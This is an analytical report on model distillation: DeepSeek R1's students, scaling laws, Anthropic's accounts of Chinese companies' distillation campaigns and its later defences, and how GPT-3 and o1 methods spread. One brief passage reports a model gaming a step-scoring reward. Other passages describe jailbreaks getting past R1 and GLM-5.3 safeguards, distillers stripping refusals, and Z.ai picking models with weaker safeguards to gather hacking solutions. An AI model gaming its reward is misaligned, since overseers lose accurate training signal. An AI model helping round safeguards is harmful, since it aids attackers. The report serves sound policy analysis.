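Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, the chance that a group contains at least one success is

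$$1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 1.6\%.$$

On average the model would have to write about 1,000 long attempts before it learned anything from the problem. A student given one correct solution can learn from it immediately. The solution also gives the student a target at every token, whereas the reward for a whole attempt doesn't show which of several thousand tokens made the difference.

DeepSeek's figures show how much compute a developer can save by training on a stronger model's outputs. R1-Zero, the experimental model before R1, went through 10,400 training steps with 512 attempts in each, or 5.3 million attempts. That took about 101,000 GPU hours (one specialised chip running for one hour), and training R1 itself took another 41,000. Creating the data for supervised training took 5,000. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't report the compute used to train the students, but a common rule of thumb is six calculations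 per parameter per token. By that rule, a student with 32 billion parameters would need roughly 1,200 to 1,700 GPU hours if the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. Creating the data and training the student would together take less than 5% of the GPU hours used for R1-Zero and R1. These figures leave out pre-training, which both sides need. They also leave out the approaches that DeepSeek tried and abandoned, such as scoring each step of the reasoning separately, which someone copying R1 doesn't have to repeat.

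DeepSeek also compared training on R1's outputs with using reinforcement learning alone. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, and the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. A model of the same size and family trained on R1's outputs scored 72.6%, and it also did better on every other test in the comparison. However, a stronger model had to produce the solutions first, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond current abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

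Copying a stronger model's outputs lets a developer avoid work that has become a larger share of the leading developers' costs. Hindustan Times reports that American developers now use more than half of their computing power for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from 5% in early 2024.

Some distillation happens without anyone planning it. DeepSeek says it trained the base model behind R1 on ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It also applied reinforcement learning to a Qwen model released in August 2024, before the first reasoning model appeared, to check that the method works without such help. That model reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard version. Published outputs can therefore help later developers, but a model can learn to reason without them.

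### How much the R1 students learned

The students' scores depended heavily on their size. The last row of the table shows scores from *Thinking with DistilQwen* (2025) for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size and family as the best student but without the distillation. MATH-500 is a set of easier competition problems, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

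| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 70 billion parameters (Llama) | 70.0% | 94.5% | 65.2% |
| 32 billion (Qwen) | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14 billion (Qwen) | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 8 billion (Llama) | 50.4% | 89.1% | 49.0% |
| 7 billion (Qwen) | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5 billion (Qwen) | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| 32 billion (Qwen), not distilled | 16.7% | 81.4% | 45.5% |

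Distillation closed almost 90% of the gap between the undistilled model and R1 on AIME, and about 64% on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on knowledge. These shares are rough because different teams ran the tests. The smallest student acquired much of the teacher's skill on easier mathematics but little of it on AIME.

R1 also needs less computation than its 671 billion parameters suggest, because it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The 32-billion-parameter student does nearly as much calculation per token, so the result doesn't show that a model that needs much less computation can do what R1 does.

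An independent test supports the low end of the table. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) measured the 1.5-billion-parameter student at 28.7% on AIME 2024, very close to DeepSeek's figure. The student scored 22.3% on AIME 2025, which took place after its release. The two results are compatible, given margins of about five points on each score, so the student had not simply memorised the older problems.

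Hindustan Times also cites a study, published in July, in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. DeepSeek appears to have used the same examples to train its R1 students. If so, the study is another measurement of those students rather than a separate experiment.

### From copied style to copied ability

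Earlier attempts at imitation had been less successful. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Human raters at first thought these models were about as good as ChatGPT. More specific tests showed that the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident style and had improved little on tasks the training data didn't cover. Using a better base model helped far more than adding imitation data. Imitation did work for narrow skills when the training examples closely matched the task.

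The R1 students trained on nearly thirty times as many tokens as the largest set that Gudibande and colleagues used, and most of their examples contained the working as well as the answer. DeepSeek had also removed the wrong answers and started from better base models. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributed, but copying a correct chain of reasoning gives a student a method it can try on new problems, which a fluent short answer doesn't provide.

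The amount of data matters most for hard problems and small students. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared DeepSeek's students with models trained on s1K, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen worked solutions. At 32 billion parameters, the s1K model matched DeepSeek's student on GPQA Diamond (60.1% against 59.6%) and nearly matched it on easier mathematics, but scored only 36.7% against 83.3% on AIME. At 1.5 billion parameters, it was far behind on all three tests. The exact AIME figures are unreliable, because the test has few problems and DeepSeek measured its own 32-billion-parameter student at 72.6%, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. The two sets of solutions came from different teachers, which could explain part of the difference.

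If that pattern holds generally, a follower could benefit somewhat from a small number of stolen or purchased transcripts, but would need far more to match the teacher on its hardest tasks, which are likely to include the dangerous ones.

A model trained on a stronger model's outputs can still pick up its style without its abilities. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) reports that a set of distilled models wrote much longer and more sophisticated-looking reasoning than an ordinary instruction-following model, yet scored lower on mathematics tests. Outsiders therefore should not infer from style alone that a capability has been copied.

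### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues studied distillation during pre-training, where the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities on ordinary web text. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicted the student's loss to within about 1%:

$$L_S = L_T + L_T^{-c_0}\,\bigl(1+r^{1/f_1}\bigr)^{-c_1 f_1}\,\bigl(A\,N_S^{-\alpha'}+B\,D_S^{-\beta'}\bigr)^{\gamma'}.$$

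Here $L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ the teacher's, and lower is better. $N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student and $D_S$ the number of tokens it learns from. The ratio $r = L_T/(d_1\widetilde{L}_S)$ compares the teacher's loss with $\widetilde{L}_S$, the loss the same student would reach through ordinary training on the same amount of data. The other letters are positive constants the researchers fitted to their results.

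The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more data, so a very large student with unlimited data has the same loss as its teacher. The formula implies that a student can never beat its teacher, although some students in the experiments did.

The rest of the second term describes the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, $L_T$ falls, but the second term grows because the teacher becomes harder for the student to imitate. Beyond some point, a better teacher produces a worse student. If the same is true of reasoning traces, a follower with small models may lose little when the leader withholds its best model, because an older one could teach them just as well, while a follower with large models would lose more.

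Distillation beats ordinary training when the teacher already exists or is useful for something else, and the amount of data or computing power available for the student is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary training does at least as well. A developer that has no teacher and wants only one student gets a better result by using all its resources to train the student directly.

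A follower that copies a rival's model meets the second condition automatically, because the rival has already trained the teacher. The threshold is harder to apply to skills that the rival's model developed through reinforcement learning. Busbridge and colleagues measured loss on web text, which is plentiful, so a developer could train on more of it instead of using a teacher. The web contains few worked examples of these skills, so the realistic alternative to distillation is for the follower to do the reinforcement learning itself. DeepSeek's comparison at 32 billion parameters is therefore a better guide for such skills.

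### How much computing power it saves

Epoch AI asked whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power could keep up. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI thinks distillation can probably cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. If the saving were threefold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would perform like one with three tenths that didn't use distillation.

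Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy. On GPQA, the models trained on R1's outputs matched models that had needed several times more pre-training, but on MATH they matched models that had needed over a hundred times more. A gap this large suggests that neither test shows how much pre-training distillation saves for general ability. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most that sixfold saving. Epoch AI also considered OpenAI's "mini" models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they came from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do noticeably worse on some tests, especially those that require recalling facts.

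The estimate has other limits. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Distilled models may also look better on popular benchmarks than they are in general use. Like Nathan Lambert, Epoch AI doubts that distillation alone can produce good reasoning in many different settings. A follower probably still needs its own reinforcement learning for that, with environments where the model can practise and programs that check the results.

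That last limit affects a follower's timetable. Distillation raises the student's success rate, which gives reinforcement learning more successful attempts to learn from. In the earlier example, a student that solves the hard problem once in 10 attempts instead of once in 1,000 gets at least one success in about 81% of its groups of 16 attempts. Distillation can therefore greatly reduce the compute a follower needs for its own reinforcement learning, but it doesn't replace that training.

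### How soon a distilled model could appear

A developer that already has a good base model could distil a new ability into it within weeks. DeepSeek used 512 chips to train R1. It spent 5,000 GPU hours creating training data, equivalent to about ten hours on all 512 chips, and the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 together took less than 12 days. Choosing prompts, collecting enough responses and testing the result would probably take longer than the computing. Epoch AI supposes that a company that learned a rival's methods would need about three months for a new training run, and distilling into an existing model avoids most of that time.

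But the follower needs outputs that demonstrate the ability. Because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, most followers could train only on outputs from its weaker public models. News of Mythos Preview could still have changed which prompts they sent to those models. For example, a follower that had been collecting general coding transcripts might have switched to security problems, and this could have affected its next release.

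### Whether dangerous capabilities transfer

Anthropic reports from its own research that distilling a frontier model can help a developer reach dangerous capabilities, including in biology and hacking, even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. The claim needs independent confirmation because Anthropic gives no scores with it and has a commercial reason to discourage distillation.

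DeepSeek's results give some support to the general idea. Only about 1.3% of the training examples were in science and engineering, but the 32-billion-parameter student scored almost 17 points higher on GPQA Diamond than its undistilled counterpart. Learning to reason carefully about mathematics and code seems to have helped it answer questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Answering exam questions is still a long way from making a weapon, and a model can't reason its way to facts it never learned.

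Hacking skills should transfer more easily than biology skills. A program can check whether a software attack works, so a follower can keep only the teacher's successful outputs for training and then continue with reinforcement learning. A program can't check a laboratory procedure that way, so the follower would have to trust the teacher's text or run real experiments. Even for hacking, general reasoning may not be enough. Kimi K3, which may have learned largely from Claude's outputs, had strong general scores but never took full control in the browser test.

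A distilled model does not inherit the original model's safeguards, according to Anthropic. This is partly because many of them are separate programs that check requests and responses on the developer's servers, so they are not in the text that a distiller collects. A student can learn to refuse if the teacher's refusals stay in the training data, but a distiller has good reason to remove them as useless responses.

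A model's safety can depend heavily on a separate filter. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time by itself and 4.3% of the time with DeepSeek's filter running. A follower that distils a dangerous capability therefore has to build its own protections.

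## Distillation campaigns reported in 2026 and the effect of limiting access

Chinese developers were already training on Claude's outputs on a large scale before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published six weeks before the announcement, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it forbids customers from training competing models on Claude's outputs without permission.

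MiniMax ran over 13 million of these exchanges, mostly to collect examples of coding and of using software tools. Moonshot ran about 3.4 million and DeepSeek about 150,000. In some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, and it used the grades as rewards in its own reinforcement learning. A follower can therefore use the leader's model to grade answers during training as well as to generate training examples.

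Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, includes that accusation in its count. In September, Anthropic reported campaigns by seven Chinese companies since its February disclosure. The table gives Anthropic's counts for each company and daily averages calculated from them.

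| Company | Disclosed | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million | – |
| Moonshot | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | – |
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 | – |
| Alibaba | June | April 22 to June 5 | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | September | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
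| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's two periods overlap, so adding up the rows would count some of its exchanges twice. The September report also covers MiniMax and SenseTime but gives no totals for them. SenseTime bought some of its transcripts from data vendors, which got them from companies that passed users' requests on to Claude. Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved at least some of those answers for training.

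These exchange counts are large compared with what distillation needs. DeepSeek trained the models it distilled from R1 on 804,745 examples, and Alibaba's September total is almost 190 times that. But exchanges don't correspond one-to-one with training examples, since one long coding task can take dozens of exchanges and the companies used many others to grade or clean data. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its reinforcement learning environments and research new model designs. Cutting off a follower's access would take away this research help as well as the training data.

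### How quickly followers turned to a new model

Anthropic released a new Claude model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to the new model. Anthropic could observe this because it had detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. A developer that is already collecting outputs can therefore start learning from a publicly released model almost at once, although it still has to train and test its own model afterwards.

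MiniMax, however, needed access to the new model to redirect its traffic there. Followers had no access to Mythos Preview, so they could not redirect their traffic to it when it was announced.

It is hard to tell whether the announcement made followers collect more. Anthropic's counts are much higher for the summer after the announcement than for the winter before it, especially for DeepSeek. But Anthropic doesn't say how long the February periods were, and it improved its detection during the year. It also released stronger public models in those months, which followers had reason to copy whether or not they had heard of Mythos. In February, Anthropic was already describing the campaigns as growing.

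The two counts for Alibaba show the difficulty. If the June count was complete, Alibaba must have averaged more than two million exchanges a day from June 6 to the end of July to reach the September total, over three times its earlier rate. But Anthropic may have found more of the spring traffic after the June count. Weekly counts from before and after April 7 would help settle this, but Anthropic has not published any.

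### Z.ai's attempt to copy hacking skills

Most of the campaigns targeted general skills such as reasoning, coding and tool use. Z.ai, which Anthropic refers to by its Chinese name, Zhipu, also targeted a dangerous capability. Its case is the clearest public example of a follower trying to distil a capability that had led another developer to restrict a model.

Z.ai began with general reasoning. Over ten days in June, it put 770,609 exchanges through a system that cleaned reasoning traces it had collected from Claude Opus 4.8. In those ten days it ran more than three million exchanges with Claude, most of them for cleaning. It also had Claude judge its own models' answers, score training data and write practice tasks with solutions and tests.

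Later, before it released GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai turned to hacking capabilities. Its researchers used public collections of known software flaws to make capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieving a hidden piece of text. They first tried to solve the challenges with Fable, Anthropic's best public model, but its stricter safeguards against hacking requests made the results worse, and Z.ai eventually gave up on using it.

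Z.ai's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and to the top model of another leading American company, which Anthropic doesn't name. According to Anthropic, they chose these two models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. The other company's model solved the puzzles, and Opus 4.6 mainly graded its answers.

GLM-5.3 later nearly matched Mythos Preview on the browser test. On Anthropic's internal test of taking full control of a program, it succeeded on 4% of the tasks and Mythos on 6%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Opus 4.6 had solved none of those tasks, so GLM-5.3 can't have learned this skill just by copying Opus 4.6's solutions. The skill could have come from the unnamed company's model, from Z.ai's own reinforcement learning or from both. Opus 4.6 could still have helped as a grader, since checking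 a solution is often easier than finding one.

Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0% on the same test, even though Anthropic attributed far more exchanges to Moonshot and DeepSeek than to Z.ai. This suggests that what a follower asks for matters more than how much it collects. Four successes in 100 are too few to prove much, but Kimi K3's result in the joint British and American browser test supports the same conclusion. Neither result fits easily with Anthropic's claim that distilling general reasoning can also transfer dangerous skills.

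We don't know how good GLM-5.3 would have been at hacking without the campaign. Z.ai said only that the skill emerged during post-training, which could include training on another model's answers as well as reinforcement learning. Part of the model's success may also come from memory. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws in open-source software. Code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model could have learned that code from public sources without copying a rival.

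Whatever Z.ai copied also didn't make GLM-5.3 as good as the best closed models at longer attacks. The model completed 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, whereas leading closed models had completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate tests.

GLM-5.3 gained the ability without gaining strong safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place.

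### What restricting Mythos Preview achieved

Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor, Mythos 5, neither of which is publicly available. Z.ai's retreat from Fable shows that strong safeguards can also stop a determined follower from copying a particular skill. Together, these observations make it unlikely that any follower learned much by training directly on the outputs of Anthropic's best hacking models.

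However, the lack of attempts to distil Mythos is weak evidence that restricting the model slowed Anthropic's rivals. People without access to a model can hardly try to distil it, so Anthropic would have seen no attempts either way. Anthropic can also see only what happens on its own systems, so it might never have found out if an employee of a partner company had passed on Mythos Preview's results.

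Anthropic's restriction could slow copying only until a rival offered a comparable model with weaker protection. When Z.ai couldn't get what it wanted from Fable, it went to a competitor. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April, had already matched an early version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. From then on, a follower could have learned much of what Mythos Preview could do from another company's public model, if it could get past that model's safeguards.

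Anthropic also did not expect to contain the capability permanently. Fasano and colleagues describe the restricted release as a head start for defenders, who used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar. The defenders had four to five and a half months before the public could download GLM-5.3. The policy succeeded in its aim of giving defenders a head start, but this does not show how much of that head start was due to the restriction.

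As a rough guess, limiting access to Mythos Preview delayed a comparable open-weight model by about two months. This assumes that Z.ai would have needed two months to train on Mythos Preview's outputs, about the time between its announcements of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which share a base model. If Anthropic had sold unguarded access in April, the comparable model could then have appeared in June instead of August.

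But Anthropic could also have sold Mythos Preview with safeguards like Fable's, which is the more realistic comparison. If those safeguards were enough to make Z.ai give up, withholding the model in April might have prevented little more distillation than releasing it with similar safeguards would have. It's unclear whether Anthropic had safeguards of that quality ready then.

It is also unclear whether the Mythos announcement caused Z.ai to pursue hacking skills. The timing and the choice of target are consistent with that explanation. But GLM-5.2, released in June, was already better at hacking than its general ability would suggest, so Z.ai may have been working on the skill before the April announcement. Nobody has published evidence from inside the company that would settle the question.

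### How far to trust the accusations

All the exchange counts come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence, using technical records of the requests and sometimes reports from other businesses that had seen the same activity. SCSP treats the counts it cites as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

Anthropic also has a political interest. It supports American limits on chip sales to China, and in February it used the campaigns to argue for them. Critics of the limits say Chinese progress shows they don't work. Anthropic replied that this progress depends "in significant part" on skills taken from American models, and that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips too. Both claims could be true, but evidence that distillation matters a great deal helps Anthropic's case for the limits.

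The accused companies' replies do little to resolve the accusations. Z.ai did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's accusations in October. SCSP notes that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about the supply of chips.

*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, is sceptical of the February counts. It accepts that distillation can help a company catch up much faster, but calls the likely effect of the three campaigns "very mixed" and DeepSeek's use of Claude quite small. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than a fifth of the number of examples it used for its R1 students. The objection is weaker for the September figures, in which DeepSeek ran 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks. The February counts may also understate distillation, since the companies may have used Claude or other American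 models in ways that nobody tracked.

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on Anthropic. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. Reuters found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. In a November 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples, which they used to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using two OpenAI models to produce training material in languages other than Chinese.

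These documents confirm that Chinese developers were training on American models' outputs long before Mythos, but they don't confirm the secret campaigns. The researchers published their methods and used a few thousand examples, whereas the reported campaigns involved 151 million exchanges.

At a meeting in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials replied that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting against actual theft, but they made no firm commitments. Distillation is legal and common, including among American companies. The Chinese government encourages it as a way to spread cheaper AI through manufacturing, though its documents contain no instruction to distil American models.

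### How much of the catching up is due to distillation

The two sides disagree most about how much distillation has helped. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

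Benchmark scores can't show whether distillation helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. SCSP warns that "convergence does not establish causation". It reports that on Epoch AI's general index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The gap therefore narrowed most before any of the campaigns for which Anthropic has given dates. Chinese developers may have been distilling earlier without anyone noticing, but better engineering would have produced the same scores.

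Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that without distillation, the gap between Chinese AI and the best American models could almost double. Hindustan Times, which cites his estimate, puts the gap at three to six months. Doubling it would make it about six to twelve months, so distillation would be saving Chinese developers roughly three to six months. The article doesn't explain how Khan arrived at his estimate, so it is best read as an informed guess, but it fits Epoch AI's view that distillation reduces the computing power a follower needs several-fold but not tenfold.

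Khan's estimate covers the whole effect of distillation, and followers would have had most of that gain even if Anthropic had never mentioned Mythos.

In July, Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's Chinese owner ByteDance, told staff that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. The Chinese technology blog LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap with the leaders but would hardly let a company overtake them. He also acknowledged that doing without it was causing ByteDance to fall behind. This suggests that distillation gives competitors a real advantage, but Zhang was explaining a business decision and gave no measurements. ByteDance can also afford weaker models for a while because it has other sources of income.

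Comparing ByteDance's lag before and after July with the lags of companies that kept distilling would be more informative. The comparison would still be imperfect, because a company that stops distilling may change other parts of its research at the same time.

### The defences introduced in autumn 2026

In October, Anthropic announced that early evidence suggests its new defences reduced the data distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent (*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, 2026). The company focused on protecting Claude's reasoning traces, which distillers value more than its final answers. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes three kinds of measure: controls on how reasoning data moves between accounts, a two-stage filter that blocks attempts to extract it, and bans, usage caps and charges for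 repeat offenders.

The defences might cost Anthropic about 5 to 7% of its revenue, Hindustan Times reports. A company would be unlikely to accept a loss of that size unless it believed the problem was serious, which lends some weight to its accusations. The defences also affect legitimate customers. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*, and several software developers have had to change their products to fit the new restrictions. Anthropic puts legitimate requests flagged by mistake at less than 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

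The claimed reduction comes from Anthropic's own measurements, which count only the extraction it detects. If some distillers found methods it can't detect, the measured amount would fall further than the real amount. Anthropic also says it doesn't know how long the defences will hold. The figure covers only Claude, and followers can use other companies' models, as Z.ai did, or keep training on Claude's final answers without the reasoning.

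Even a cut of this size may leave a large follower with useful amounts of data. At Alibaba's average rate from May to July, a 90% reduction would leave about 164,000 exchanges a day. Alibaba could then collect in five days as many exchanges as DeepSeek had examples for its R1 students. A 99% reduction would leave about 16,400 a day, and collecting the same number would take seven weeks. Matching a leading model takes far more data than that, so the defences could still slow a follower that wanted broad ability. They would be less effective against one that wanted one narrow skill and needed only a modest number of good examples.

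Any slowdown would also take time to appear, because followers can keep training on data they collected before October. That data will become less useful as the leading models gain new abilities. Sebastian Raschka's comparison of general scores put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind in December, near the short end of the range that Hindustan Times gives for Chinese models. That doesn't suggest a slowdown at Moonshot, but the company could have trained the model largely on older data.

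Models that followers begin training in 2027 should give a better indication of the effect of limiting access, but new chip restrictions will make that effect harder to isolate. On November 16, five weeks after Anthropic announced its defences, the American government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. If Chinese developers fall further behind in 2027, the cause may be a shortage of chips, a shortage of Claude's reasoning traces, or both. Comparing them with ByteDance could help separate the two explanations, because tighter chip limits would affect ByteDance too, while a company that had already stopped distilling would lose little from Anthropic's defences.

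## Published, reconstructed and leaked techniques

A follower that can't copy a model's outputs may still be able to copy the method behind it. Developers vary widely in how much of their methods they disclose. DeepSeek published R1's weights along with a paper on how it trained the model. OpenAI described its 2020 language model GPT-3 in detail but did not release the weights, and in 2024 it disclosed very little about how it built its first reasoning model, o1. Yet rivals took far longer to copy GPT-3 than to produce something comparable to o1.

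### What full publication saves

Publishing the weights removes the lag for anyone who only wants to use the model. People who downloaded R1 in January 2025 had its abilities that day. The paper matters more to developers who want to build the same abilities into their own models.

The core of the recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* is short. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave its base model problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and rewarded correct answers in the right format. It skipped the usual first stage, in which a model learns from worked examples, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

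A reader also learns what to avoid. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which maps how research projects developed, gives DeepSeek's reasons for dropping two approaches early on. One was scoring each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step or to judge whether an unfinished argument was right, and the model learned to exploit the scoring system. The other was tree search, which explores many possible continuations and pursues those that a second model rates as promising. DeepSeek could not train a good enough second model.

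Other teams reproduced the basic effect within days. For about $30, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, used the recipe to train a model with 3 billion parameters on a number puzzle, and the model learned to check its own work.

Matching DeepSeek's scores was harder. In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that it had followed the published method with a Qwen model of the same size as DeepSeek's and reached only 30% on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's 47%. The team suspected that DeepSeek had left out important details. After making its own changes, it reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. One change loosened the clip, a limit on how far a single update can shift the probability of a token. In the revised version of its paper, DeepSeek gives the value it used for this setting and describes it as crucial.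 *DAPO* came out two months after DeepSeek's paper, so a well-equipped team needed up to two months to match the score, even with a fairly complete paper to follow.

Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek did not publish its training data with the revised paper either. But Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* quotes Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, as saying that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand".

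*Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study of GPT-3 and eight similar models for Rethink Priorities, estimates how much each part of a publication helps other developers. OpenAI had published GPT-3's training settings, and Cottier thinks that knowing all of them saves a follower about 8% of the computing power it needs (90% interval: 1% to 20%). The settings saved EleutherAI, an independent research collective, about a month. The lack of open training code added about two months to EleutherAI's work but only two weeks to Meta's. The lack of suitable training data and code to prepare it added another four weeks to EleutherAI's work.

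These are rough judgements, and the interval around Cottier's estimate that EleutherAI saved a month includes zero. But they suggest that published code helps a small group much more than a large company, whose engineers can write their own.

### GPT-3: a published method without the model

Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, in May 2022. By Cottier's count, this was 23 months after OpenAI's paper. He found that the main obstacle for developers trying to catch up was computing power, and the second was a shortage of people who had trained large models. Ideas and data were much less of a problem, because most of the ideas were public and data was cheap by comparison. In an average project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries.

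Training a model like GPT-3 became cheaper while other developers waited to build one. Rethink Priorities estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 but only $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B, partly because Meta's newer chips were up to six times as efficient. Cheaper computing helps developers generally, and it would have helped Meta even if OpenAI had published nothing.

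A follower could also use money to make up for missing know-how. Cottier thinks only the three to seven best AI labs could have replicated GPT-3 with a total computing budget of about $2 million. With $10 million, a developer could have afforded more failed runs and needed only about four people with two years of relevant experience between them.

The leading rivals moved much faster than Meta. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. It already had the chips, data and engineers, but Cottier thinks that it and Google had not known such models were worth building. GPT-3 served as an existence proof, and the details in OpenAI's paper added little.

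OpenAI and DeepMind also delayed publishing their papers. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine months, partly to postpone wide access to powerful models. He believes both delays slowed the spread significantly, but he didn't estimate by how much. He thinks that without the published papers, another developer would have taken about six months to discover either a model like GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it, with an uncertainty interval of 1 to 18 months.

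Until OPT-175B, developers usually got a model like GPT-3 by training a variation on the published design. Nine such models appeared, and none of their developers made the weights widely available. Meta then offered OPT-175B's weights to approved researchers. Hundreds to thousands of people could qualify, far more than had ever built such a model, so open publication became the main way to get one. GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and Z.ai, was among the models that followed.

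Earlier, smaller releases also helped. Meta and EleutherAI both used Megatron-LM, training software that the chip company Nvidia had published in 2019. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which every published tool, dataset or smaller model makes it easier to rebuild a closed model. A leading developer that keeps its own method secret can't stop others from using these releases to work out what it withheld.

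### Reconstructing o1 from a few hints

OpenAI gave other developers much less information when it announced o1 on September 12, 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length before answering. It also included several sample reasoning traces and two graphs, one showing that AIME scores rose with more computing power in training and the other that they rose with more thinking time.

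OpenAI did not describe the algorithm, the rewards or the training problems. It also hid o1's full reasoning traces from users, citing "competitive advantage" among other reasons. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train on the traces.

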